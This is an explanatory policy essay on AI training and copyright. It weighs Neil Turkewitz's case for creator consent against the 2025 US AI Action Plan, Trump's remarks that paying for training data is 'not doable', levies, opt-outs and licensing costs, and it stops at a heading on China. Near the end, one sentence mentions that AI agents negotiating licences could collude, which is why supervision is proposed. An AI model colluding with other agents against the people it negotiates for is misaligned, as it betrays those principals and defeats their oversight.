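# Neil Turkewitz on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and copyright

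## Turkewitz, the Action Plan and the President's remarks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on text, images and music, much of it under copyright owned by others. Whether the companies need the owners' permission, and whether they owe them money, has been in dispute since the first lawsuits that followed the launch of ChatGPT. On 23 July 2025 the White House released a 28-page national strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). President Donald Trump launched it with a speech in which he said that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every book and article that goes into their systems. Neil Turkewitz, a copyright commentator who spent most of his career in the recording industry, disagrees and believes developers should not train on creators' work without permission.

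Turkewitz worked until 2016 for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record labels. Its chairman, Cary Sherman (2016), in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, announced the departure on 17 May of that year. Turkewitz was then Executive Vice President, International, and had been there for 29 years, which puts his arrival at about 1987. The job was largely diplomacy on behalf of copyright owners. Sherman credits him with leading the RIAA's work on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that obliges member states to protect intellectual property to a minimum standard, and on the WIPO Internet Treaties, which adapted copyright to digital networks. He also sat on the other side of the table, in a sense. As Geoffrey Manne (2016), in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*, records, he was vice-chairman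 of the industry committee that advises the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative on intellectual property. (Manne rounds the RIAA years up to 30; the employer's own figure is the safer one.)

After the RIAA, Turkewitz moved into policy writing, joining the International Center for Law & Economics, a research institute, as Senior Policy Counsel in November 2016 and starting to write for the blog Truth on the Market. The institute's current profile, International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Turkewitz*, describes him as a policy adviser who runs his own consultancy, works on copyright, digital trade and internet governance, and belongs to the Artist Rights Alliance, an advocacy group for musicians. These affiliations matter when reading him because the rightsholder, meaning whoever owns the copyright in a work, is often a company and not the person who made it. A label,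 for example, may own the recording that a musician sang on. Turkewitz spent three decades with the labels and now belongs to a group for the artists, and "permission" can mean permission from either.

### Training and fair use

Developers give a model its abilities by training it. In outline, the developer of a language model collects works, stores copies of them and converts the text into short units called tokens. A program then has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right answer slightly more likely. The program repeats this across the whole collection. The result is a set of weights, not a library of texts, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. More and better text generally makes a better model, which gives companies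 a commercial reason to use protected works. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, wrote in an opinion quoted by the Mass Law Blog that companies have been "unable to resist the temptation" to feed such works into their models.

The legal problem starts with the copies. Under US copyright law the rightsholder has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and a developer who downloads a million books to train on them has reproduced a million books. Unless the developer has a licence, an agreement that permits the use on stated terms and usually for a fee, the main defence is fair use. This is the rule, in section 107 of the Copyright Act, that some uses of copyrighted work need no permission. The statute gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples, but it has no list of approved uses that settles a case. Judges weigh four factors instead:

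- The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", that is, whether it has a new purpose or character or merely stands in for the original. Developers say that extracting patterns from a novel is a very different thing from publishing it.
- The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel or a song has stronger protection than a factual text such as a directory, and an unpublished work more than a published one.
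- The amount used, in proportion to the whole work. Developers normally copy works entire, which on its face counts against them, though judges have accepted complete copies where the purpose required them.
- The effect on the market for the work or on its value. Here the argument is about whether a model's output competes with the originals, and whether developers who train for free destroy a market in training licences that would otherwise exist.

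No single factor decides whether a use is fair, and the same developer could win on one set of facts and lose on another. If a judge finds fair use, the developer needs no permission and owes no payment; otherwise, the developer has infringed. Intermediate arrangements would need another legal basis. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, has sections on two of them: extended collective licensing, where one body grants licences for a whole class of works, including works whose owners never joined it, and opt-outs, where developers may use a work until the rightsholder objects.

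### How the Plan came about

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, and directed his officials to write an action plan to achieve that goal. The administration had therefore set the goal before anybody outside the government commented.

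The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then held a public consultation from 6 February to 15 March. On 24 April the federal coordination office for computing research, NITRD (2025), published 10,068 responses from companies, universities, trade groups, state and local governments and private individuals.

Copyright was one of the sharpest conflicts in the submissions. Axios' *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google both told the White House that their use of copyrighted material was a matter of national security. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost fair use. Both companies wanted the President or Congress to guarantee their ability to train on copyrighted work. Meta made the bluntest request, asking the government to declare training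 on publicly available data "unequivocally fair use", as Creative Collaboration's *Trump sides with Big Tech in AI copyright debate* (2025) reports. These requests suggest that the law was unsettled, since companies fully confident of winning in court would have had less need for a guarantee.

Creators' groups asked the government to keep the existing rules. The News/Media Alliance, which represents newspapers and other publishers, called for strong copyright protection. Its chief executive, Danielle Coffey, said that looser standards for other people's work might suit OpenAI in the short run but would be bad for everyone in the long run. More than 400 entertainers, including Paul McCartney and Ben Stiller, signed a letter warning that AI leadership "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries". They said that American arts and entertainment support over 2.3 million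 jobs. Vermillio, a startup that earns its money from protected intellectual property, ran OpenAI's proposals through ChatGPT and included the resulting criticism in its filing to the government.

Axios also reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all already signed deals to pay for some of the content they wanted, which complicates the companies' position. Axios disclosed that it has such a deal with OpenAI.

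### The text of the Plan

The resulting Action Plan, released in July, has three parts: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Three of the President's advisers signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They write that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which they compare to the space race. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

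Nearly everything else in the plan follows from that premise. In the innovation pillar, the White House recommends that agencies find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary AI funding. It also recommends that the government encourage openly available models. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and domestic chip factories. The international pillar covers exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on the chips that rivals can buy. The three pillars contain 30 topic headings.

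None of the 30 is copyright. Neither "copyright" nor "fair use" appears in the document. "Intellectual property" occurs once, on page 12, in a sentence about the need to address "security risks to American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". The document recommends there that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and others help leading AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The passage therefore concerns the developers' own intellectual property, not work they might take from others, such as a songwriter's catalogue.

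A few other passages touch on related subjects without addressing copyright. The White House wants the world's largest scientific datasets, with "respect for individual rights", but the rights it specifies are civil liberties, privacy and confidentiality. It would have federally funded researchers disclose only the "non-proprietary" datasets that their AI models use. The page on synthetic media covers faked evidence in court and mentions an existing law against sexual deepfakes, but doesn't cover imitations of a singer's voice. The deregulation pages don't contain a hidden copyright policy either, though they are perhaps the most likely place to look for one. Fair use is in a statute that judges apply, so an agency doesn't change it by repealing its own rules.

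Commentators quickly noticed the gap. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called it "a surprising snub to the AI industry", which is fair, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for a guarantee and the Plan contains none. But the creators had asked for a commitment too, and they didn't get one either. The Association of American Publishers initially responded well to parts of the Plan, before Trump spoke.

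### The speech

Trump gave the speech in Washington on the day the Plan was released, at a summit organised by the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group linking technologists and politicians. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD were in the audience. Trump spoke for about 54 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, the copyright passage starts at about the nineteenth minute and lasts just under two minutes. Though short, it is prominent, because copyright was the first practical matter he turned to, right after promising to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

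Trump said the country needed common sense, starting with "a common sense application of artificial and intellectual property rules" (the odd phrase is in both transcripts). He said nobody could have a successful AI programme while having to pay for every article or book. He paraphrased the rightsholders' position as "Gee, I read a book. I'm supposed to pay somebody", and replied that "you just can't do it because it's not doable". He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that this does not mean the person has broken copyright law or must "make deals with every content provider".

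Trump then brought up China. "China's not doing it," he said, adding that the United States was leading China "very, very substantially" and that American companies "have to be able to play by the same set of rules". He went on to say that a developer cannot stop to settle what to pay whom each time a work goes into "this vast intelligence machine".

"Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article," Trump said at the end, but if someone reads an article and learns from it, "we have to allow AI to use that pool of knowledge" without "the complexity of contract negotiations", which he said would number in the thousands. A second transcript of the passage, IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)* (2025), differs from Rev's by a few small words, but the meaning is the same.

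Trump's wording leaves more open than the headlines suggested. He kept saying "every" (every article, every content provider, every single time). Read strictly, that rules out paying all owners but allows paying some, as the large companies already did. His closing demand is wider, since it would spare developers the negotiations altogether. He never used the term "fair use", and he moved from what a person may do with a book to what a company may do with a machine without addressing the difference. His concession about copying is the hardest part to interpret. Training involves copying, so if he meant the concession literally, it would forbid the training he was defending. More likely he was thinking of a model that reproduces someone's article in its output, and was treating training as a kind of reading.

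Trump's next sentence was "We also have to have a single federal standard, not 50 different states". It began a new subject, the state laws that regulate AI, though it can easily be mistaken for the conclusion of the copyright passage. He spent the following minutes on governors, lawsuits and, as an example, California's car emission rules.

### Two statements on one day

Much of the coverage treated the Plan and the President's speech as one thing. The headline of Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), for example, attributes to the Plan a position that appears only in the speech. Others distinguished between the two. Complete Music Update's *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025) reported that the Plan contained nothing on the copyright obligations of AI companies and that the President had gone further on stage.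 The Recording Academy, the musicians' body behind the Grammy awards, referred to his "informal remarks". On the other side of the copyright debate, Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favours broad rights to use information, also kept them separate. It praised Trump for defending "the rights to read and learn", including for AI training, but regretted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that the Plan had no means of protecting those rights.

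The distinction between the Plan and the speech matters for any criticism of the policy, including Turkewitz's. An objection to the claim that payment is "not doable" applies to the speech. A critic can fault the Plan for what it omits, or for pursuing dominance without a place for the people whose work the models depend on, but cannot accuse it of abolishing a right it never mentions. Neither changed the law, because the Plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and a President's opinion of fair use does not bind a judge.

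Administration officials said much the same to the press that day. Mohar Chatterjee (2025), in *Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch*, reported for Politico that the Plan "did not wade into copyright" and that officials said the question should be left to the courts. So the President had announced what the answer must be while his staff were saying that judges should decide it. The administration later put both positions in writing. *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*, by Pinsent Masons, describes a policy framework in which the administration says it believes training does not violate copyright law and wants the courts to settle the point.

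## Turkewitz's case for consent

A search found no statement by Turkewitz on the Action Plan or on Trump's speech. His case for consent, meaning the rightsholder's permission before a use begins, comes from a review he published on Medium on 29 May 2024, almost fourteen months before the Plan. The review covers a draft of Pasquale and Sun's *Consent and Compensation* (2024), in which the two law professors proposed a levy on AI developers. Kaufman's *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (2025), published in a Columbia law journal, quotes a long paragraph of the review with evident approval. Roy Kaufman is an executive of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences to published work, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

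The argument has roughly five premises. The numbering and most of the wording are a reconstruction.

1. Training is a "thoroughly consumptive use" of a work. A single licence for training might exhaust everything the work is worth.
2. A use that can do this is a central economic use of the work, not a secondary one.
3. For central uses, the owner must be able to decide beforehand whether to agree and on what terms. Rules that let the use start without agreement undermine the value of the deal.
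4. The international copyright treaties demand the same.
5. Conditions "extraneous to the exercise of consent" must not obstruct the owner's decision. A national goal, such as leading the world in AI, is a condition of that kind.

Therefore, a developer needs permission before training, whatever the government hopes to gain from the model. The first four premises closely follow what Turkewitz wrote. The second half of the fifth is an inference, because Trump had not yet made AI dominance official policy when the review appeared.

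### What training consumes

"Consumptive" is an odd word for training a model on a novel, because the text survives and the publisher can go on selling it. The model might, however, use up the demand. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) gives the example of artists with a distinctive style, who may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a model can generate very cheap substitutes. The illustrator Karla Ortiz used the same verb as Turkewitz when she told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that generative AI "uniquely consumes and exploits the innovation of others". Her testimony appears in *The Global Creative Community Stands Unified Against Unchecked AI Use*, a collection of statements compiled by the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners.

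Kaufman quotes Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, who argues that works "continue to be exploited by the model" after training ends. A record label that licenses a song for one advertisement can charge again for the next, but if Charlesworth is right, a label that licenses the song for training sells a very long series of uses at once.

The premise is more convincing for some works than for others. Background music and stock photographs compete directly with what a model produces. Much of a newspaper's value lies in tomorrow's edition, which no model has trained on, so its publisher still has something to sell. Kaufman also mentions that his company's licences are non-exclusive, so several customers can pay for the same article. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that one transaction exhausts the whole value. Turkewitz rightly qualified the premise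 with "might". But he then rejects the alternatives to consent for training in general, and a premise that holds only for some works doesn't support that conclusion.

### The treaty argument

Turkewitz cites three sources of international law: the Berne Convention of 1886, the WIPO Internet Treaties and TRIPS. He knows the last two from his years at the RIAA. His case for consent relies on two rules.

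One is the ban on formalities, which forbids a country from making foreign authors fill in forms or post notices to have their rights. Turkewitz argues that an opt-out is a formality, because an author who fails to file an objection loses control of the work.

The other is the three-step test, which limits the exceptions a country may write into its copyright law. An exception to the reproduction right must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with a "normal exploitation" of the work (roughly, the ordinary ways owners earn money from it), and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. In the review, Turkewitz concedes that levies "might mitigate some of the likely prejudice" of unlicensed use, which can help an exception pass the third step. But levies don't help with the second, so if training conflicts with normal exploitation, he considers a levy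 unlawful however large the payment.

Kaufman cites a count by *Variety*, which found more than two dozen publicly confirmed deals between content owners and AI developers by October 2024. These deals are some evidence that licensing for training is a normal exploitation. The argument is slightly circular, though, because developers sign such deals partly because owners say the law requires them, which is the point in dispute.

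The point about formalities is also open to dispute. The members of the European Union belong to the Berne Convention, and since 2019 EU law has let companies mine works to which they have lawful access unless the owner reserves the right. European legislators evidently did not think Berne forbids every opt-out as a formality. Berne also lets each country treat its own authors less generously than foreign ones, and American law does not let anyone sue under the Convention directly, so it does little for an American songwriter suing an American developer. The treaties put more pressure on Congress, which would risk a trade dispute if it passed an opt-out or a levy covering books and music from around the world.

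They do give the fifth premise some support. The three-step test has no exception for technological leadership. TRIPS has a separate security exception, but it covers nuclear material, military supplies, and war or other international emergencies. Wanting to stay ahead in a commercial technology isn't obviously any of these.

### Cost, barrier or limit

Part of the dispute is over whether an owner's right is a cost, a barrier or a limit. Someone who sees it as a cost will ask how high it is and whether the project can bear it. Someone who sees it as a barrier will look for a way to remove it, and will look harder the more the goal matters. A limit determines which means are permissible, however valuable the goal. For a company building a factory, the price of steel is a cost, a river across the site is a barrier, and the neighbour's ownership of the next field is a limit. Even if the neighbour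 is in the company's way, the company has no claim to the field.

Most opponents of a consent rule describe it as a barrier. In an October 2023 filing that Kaufman quotes, Microsoft told the Copyright Office that any requirement to obtain consent "would chill AI innovation". *Courts must not let copyright law strangle AI*, an opinion piece The Hill published after the Action Plan came out, argued that none of the Plan's policies could succeed if restrictive readings of copyright stifled the technology early. When Trump said that paying for everything is "not doable", he moved from complaining about cost to describing a barrier.

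Copyright owners' advocates also slip into this language. The Copyright Alliance writes in *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* that getting permission "may be a speed bump for AI companies" but will benefit them in the end. This describes permission as a small barrier, which invites the reply that it should be removed. The heads of three publishers' and authors' groups came closer to describing a limit in April 2024, when they wrote that copyright is "not a minor inconvenience" for inventors and investors to disregard.

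Turkewitz wants consent to operate in an "unobstructed" environment. His concern is that the developer's convenience might obstruct the owner's decision, rather than the other way round. He allows that opt-outs and levies might suit secondary uses, so his limit protects only central uses. Whether training is a central use depends on the economic claim in the first premise.

### An opt-out in practice: Sora 2

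*A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) gives YouTube as a familiar example of an opt-out system and Spotify as an example of an opt-in one. OpenAI took the opt-out approach with Sora 2, a video-generating model it released on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing the videos. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their work to appear. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes how one user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

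The policy counts silence as agreement, which Turkewitz had objected to in general terms the year before. McDonald's has lawyers who will notice within hours if its clown appears in a video, but an illustrator with one moderately popular character may never learn that it has been used. Opting out also would not undo any training that had already taken place. It could only keep a character out of the videos, and training is the use that Turkewitz calls consumptive.

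OpenAI changed course within a week. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, reported on 6 October that all copyright holders would soon be able to decide whether and how Sora 2 recreated their work. By then users had made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, some of them offensive. The original default therefore seems to have been a business choice rather than a technical necessity. The reversal is weaker evidence about AI training in general, because a handful of companies own the most famous characters, and asking Nintendo for permission is much easier than asking everyone who has posted a short story online.

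In the week of Trump's speech, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the opposite default, a rule close to the third premise. According to Publishers Weekly, their bill would make AI firms liable for training on copyrighted works or personal data without explicit consent, and would let individuals sue in federal court, alone or as a class.

### Would payment be enough?

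Pasquale and Sun share much of Turkewitz's alarm. They write that most AI firms do not pay the people whose songs, drawings and books their models need, and that AI therefore threatens to "destabilize the very knowledge ecosystem it relies on". They propose requiring developers to remove the works of owners who object and to pay a levy that would go to owners whose work they use without a licence.

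Turkewitz lists levies among the mechanisms to "eschew", along with opt-outs, extended collective licences and other licences that the owner cannot refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a levy raises $500 million a year and an agency divides it equally among 50 million works, so that each work earns its owner $10. An illustrator whose style the model can imitate might have asked for $50,000, or might have refused at any price. A better formula could pay her more, but the developer still wouldn't need her consent. Turkewitz insists on what lawyers call a property rule for training, under which developers can use a work only if its owner agrees. A levy is a liability rule, which lets them override the owner's right by paying a set price.

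Removing objectors' works restores some power to refuse, but it comes late. Deleting a book from a collection does not undo the changes it has already caused in a model's weights. To undo them reliably, the developer would have to retrain the model without the book.

The levy has one advantage that the quoted passage does not address. If developers needed consent for every work, they would probably sign with the big labels and publishers and leave out a poet with two slim collections, because negotiating with her would cost more than her poems would fetch. She would keep the right to refuse but earn nothing, whereas a levy would pay her at least a small amount.

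Voluntary collective licensing, in which owners choose to join a body that licenses their works together, might narrow the gap. It is not on Turkewitz's list; he objects to extended collective licensing. Kaufman's company added AI rights to its annual corporate licence in July 2024, and he says the licence covers hundreds of thousands of users. But it is for internal use by companies, which is very different from training a model for sale to the public.

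### Copyright's public purpose

The most serious objection to Turkewitz's case concerns the purpose of copyright. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights in order "To promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Issues in Science and Technology's *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* traces this tradition to a British statute of 1710, "An Act for the Encouragement of Learning". If copyright is a tool for spreading knowledge, it should give way where it hinders that purpose, and a technology that helps millions of people learn and write seems like a good reason for it to do so.

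The Copyright Act works this way. Congress made the owner's exclusive rights subject to fair use from the start, so if training is fair use, the developer has not infringed them. Saying that permission must come first therefore assumes that training isn't fair use, which is the point in dispute. American law also sometimes allows use with payment but without permission. Since 1909, musicians have been able to record their own versions of a song at a rate set by law, once it has been released on record with its owner's permission. Recording is one of the main uses of a song. The Berne Convention specifically allows this licence, so the example weakens Turkewitz's policy argument more than his treaty argument. The government can also take land, including the neighbour's field, for public use if it pays fair compensation.

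Mantegna (2024) argues in *ARTificial* that earlier expansions of copyright made the law more complex and stifled innovation. She argues that expanding it further to deal with AI might do the same and still fail to secure creators' consent, credit and pay.

Turkewitz's writing supports a reply that accepts copyright's public purpose. He says that both international law and "sound public policy" require consent. The Constitution also lets Congress promote progress by giving authors an "exclusive Right" for a limited time. If a single training deal can exhaust a work's value, and developers may skip the deal, people have less reason to make new works. The public then loses those works and whatever future models might have learned from them. Kaufman closes with a similar point from the Supreme Court, which wrote in a case about Andy Warhol's prints that payments are "incentives for artists to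 create original works in the first place".

A levy would also pay creators. The incentive argument shows that they should get money, perhaps a lot of it, but not that they must be asked. To get from compensation to consent, Turkewitz has to add that only an owner who can refuse will get a proper price. That is plausible for a star or a major label, but much less so for the poet, because the developer would lose nothing if the poet refused.

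Consent can also be defended without relying on incentives. Zachary Catanzaro, writing in a New York University law journal, calls incentive theory increasingly irrelevant and would base copyright on moral rights such as attribution, integrity and consent. A creator's refusal would then count even if it left the public worse off. But moral rights belong to the person who made the work, and American law recognises them only for a narrow class of visual art. A singer who signed away her recordings years ago may have no say when the label licenses them for AI training. Turkewitz's 2024 argument, which refers to transactions and normal exploitation, protects the label's consent at least as well as the singer's.

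## Three reasons given for not paying: learning, practicality and China

Each of Trump's three reasons doesn't depend on the others. If a model learns the way a reader does, developers owe nothing, even where paying would be easy. If no company can make a deal with every copyright owner, that is true whatever happens in China. And if the United States would lose its lead by making developers pay, that would be true even if training were simply copying.

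### Learning

The learning argument has two premises:

1. A person who learns something from a book owes the author nothing for having learned it.
2. A model in training does what that person does, in every respect that matters for payment.

Therefore, the developer owes the author nothing either.

The first premise is sound but limited. Copyright covers the words a writer chose, not the facts and ideas in them, and a student who learns chemistry from a textbook can use it without paying a royalty. Some critics of the big AI companies would extend this to machines. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge called the Action Plan a handout to entrenched technology companies, yet he agreed with Trump about reading and learning, and he listed access to training data among the real constraints on AI innovation. McSherry and Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights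 group, warn in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that a narrower fair use rule would also affect researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. A rule aimed at OpenAI might well apply to a graduate student who uses software to analyze ten thousand novels.

But the premise leaves out how the reader got the book. Usually she bought it, or a library did, and the author earned something from the sale. Some developers downloaded pirated copies instead. Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, recounts from court records that Meta began by seeking licences, found most of the works it wanted on the pirate site LibGen, and gave up on licensing after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also downloaded books from pirate sites. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the alternative as a "legal/practice/business slog". If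 developers are to be treated like readers, they should pay at least the price of one copy of each book. That isn't much, since a million books at $20 each cost $20 million.

The second premise is weaker. Unlike a reader, a developer copies the book at least once and usually several times. The scale also differs greatly. Sag (2025) reports in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 250,000 years.

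Scale changes how learning affects authors, even though a defender can fairly reply that repetition doesn't make an innocent act wrong. Free learning does authors little harm when the learners are people, because people read slowly and write even more slowly. A novelist who absorbs another writer's style might publish one book a year, while a model can produce imitations for millions of customers at once.

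A guest author who runs a licensing firm offers a more careful version of the analogy in The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026). He compares training to education, and inference (running the model to answer a customer) to professional practice. A university earns nothing each time an engineer applies a concept learned years earlier, so he expects the lasting income to come from inference. But the engineer did pay tuition, and his version of the analogy only moves the payment to a later stage.

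Judges have also used the comparison with human learners, and have disagreed about it. The comparison is a good reason why nobody should own the general knowledge inside a model, but it doesn't explain why the copying that put the knowledge there should be free.

### Practicality

Trump's claim that payment is "not doable" depends on two assumptions: that a successful model needs text from a vast number of owners, and that no developer can reach agreement with all of them. Even if both are true, they don't show that developers should pay nobody. That conclusion also requires the assumption that a developer who can't pay everyone needn't pay anyone.

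Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub made an even stronger claim in their 2023 filing to the Copyright Office, saying that licensing at the necessary scale was not feasible "even when the identity of a work and its owner is known". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) quotes the passage. Microsoft has since signed quite a few licensing deals. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a running count by the newsletter Media and the Machine, listed 91 public deals by June 2026. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft.

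Other counts are higher. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 deals as of April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. In Britain, the Publishers Association expected the number of publishers active in this market to nearly double by the end of 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026). In October 2025, the Copyright Alliance cited such deals to the White House science office as evidence that the market works. It argued that developers pay for chips and cloud computing as a cost of doing business and should treat copyrighted works the same way.

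Sag, a law professor, thinks the deals prove less than this. Reddit sold OpenAI and Google access to its users' posts, but it doesn't own the copyright in them and couldn't have sued for infringement. He describes the Axel Springer and News Corp agreements as fees for paywalled articles and for the right to show summaries in ChatGPT. So a count of "AI licensing deals" mixes permission to train with other things developers buy. The deals do show that large owners and large developers can agree on a price, but they are little guide to what happens when an owner can offer only permission to train, without extras such as a reliable data feed.

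#### What a million books would cost

Books are a good test because they have identifiable owners and at least a rough price. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, as Copyhype notes. The settlement covered roughly half a million titles, at about $3,000 each. This is an imperfect guide to a licence fee because Anthropic was paying for past piracy, with a trial approaching, and didn't buy the right to train on the books in future. For comparison, HarperCollins negotiated a deal in 2024 in which a technology company paid $5,000 a title for a three-year licence.

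The other side of the comparison is Anthropic's spending. Figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, imply first-half costs of $17.0 billion ($16.3 billion of revenue plus a $0.7 billion operating loss). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September. If costs in the last quarter only match those in the third, Anthropic will spend about $52 billion in 2026.

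| Books | Price per book | Total | Share of Anthropic's estimated 2026 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3,000 | $3 billion | 6% |
| 1 million | $5,000 | $5 billion | 10% |
| 5 million | $3,000 | $15 billion | 29% |

A million books at the settlement price would therefore cost a leading developer $3 billion. Anthropic spent more than that in the third quarter alone on computing capacity rented at short notice. Five million books would be a serious expense, though a buyer of that size would presumably bargain for a lower price. The table leaves out the cost of negotiating, but a few large publishers control many of the titles, which should limit that cost. "Not doable" is therefore wrong for books. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*, reaches a similar conclusion about publishers' works and says that developers put speed to market ahead of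 compliance with copyright law.

#### Why the sum fails for the web

A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens long, so a million of them contain 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3. At the same price per token, the full 15 trillion would cost about $350 billion, more than six times Anthropic's estimated costs for the year. Nobody would pay book prices for forum posts, but a much lower price would make some payments too small to be practical. If a developer divided $3 billion across the whole collection by length, the author of a 500-word blog post would get about 13 cents, which is less than it would cost to have a clerk find her email address.

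Sag bases his argument on this gap. He says training data is valuable in bulk, but any single work contributes close to nothing, and nobody actively manages most works. Buying from the biggest owners wouldn't close the gap. He estimates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Llama 3 trained on, and even then the text would lack variety.

Owners' groups answer that collective licensing was invented for this problem. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* cites the Copyright Clearance Center, which began with photocopying permissions in 1978, and the societies that collect performance fees for musicians. Sag replies that the musicians' societies have data on which songs get played. ASCAP, an American society, makes no direct deposit for less than $1, so owners whose songs are rarely played get nothing. A society for language models couldn't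 tell which works shaped an answer, so it would have to divide the money equally, and most shares would be too small to send.

The Copyright Clearance Center describes its collective licences as opt-in, so they don't cover a blogger who has never heard of it. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* counts more than a dozen intermediary companies, but finds that direct deals with developers are out of reach for the vast majority of publishers, let alone individuals. Extended collective licensing or a levy could cover the blogger too, but Turkewitz rejects both. The practical objection is strongest against the permission rule he prefers, because a developer can pay for a work without finding its owner but must find the owner to get permission.

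Software might eventually lower the cost of asking for permission. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment for creators and users, under supervision because the agents could collude or coordinate badly. Two agents could perhaps negotiate a 13-cent deal for less than 13 cents. Somebody would still have to connect each work to an agent, which won't happen for much of the old web.

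Copyhype replies more bluntly that the companies helped create the difficulty by treating everything as free from the start, which kept a normal market from developing. That is persuasive for books and journalism, where sellers existed and developers ignored them. It is much less persuasive for a forum post from 2009, which developers would have to leave out under a strict consent rule. Sag doubts that anyone could train a cutting-edge model on licensed and public-domain works alone.

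### Would licensing entrench the largest firms?

Michael Carrier and Derek Slater raise a related objection. They argue that if copyright owners can insist on permission, only the richest developers will be able to buy it, which would lock in companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. The writer Wendy Grossman has the same worry in net.wars' *Conundrum*, where she observes that the only organisations able to license everything are "the companies we're already mad at".

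The book sum gives this some support. Three billion dollars is about 6% of Anthropic's estimated costs for 2026, but about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic could afford that bill now, but it might have crippled the company a year earlier, and a start-up today would be even less able to pay it.

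Copyhype replies that nobody says chip makers or engineers should work for nothing so that small AI companies can compete, and that authors shouldn't be treated differently. Unlicensed data also costs money. Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google Books to run a book-scanning project that cost "tens of millions of dollars", and it kept the existence of the resulting dataset a trade secret. Few newcomers could afford such a project. Copyhype argues that if works were tradeable, companies could assemble licensed datasets and sell them at several price levels, as software firms do.

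The comparison with chips shows that authors have as good a claim to payment as other suppliers, but not that adding another large bill is harmless to competition. Copyhype's argument about the source of the concentration is stronger. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Free books would not let a newcomer match those commitments.

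The concentration argument is more convincing for universities and small companies that train modest models for a narrow purpose. They spend far less on computing, so licences would take a larger share of their budgets. Prices tied to a buyer's size or revenue would help, but copyright owners who are free to refuse licences could still turn small customers away. Small publications are in much the same position as sellers. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *A boarded-up high street* points out that blogs and minor journals lack the bargaining power to get deals at all.

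### China

The "China's not doing it" argument holds only if Chinese developers don't have to pay, paying would slow American firms enough to make them lose the AI race, and winning that race is worth the loss to creators.

#### What Chinese developers must do

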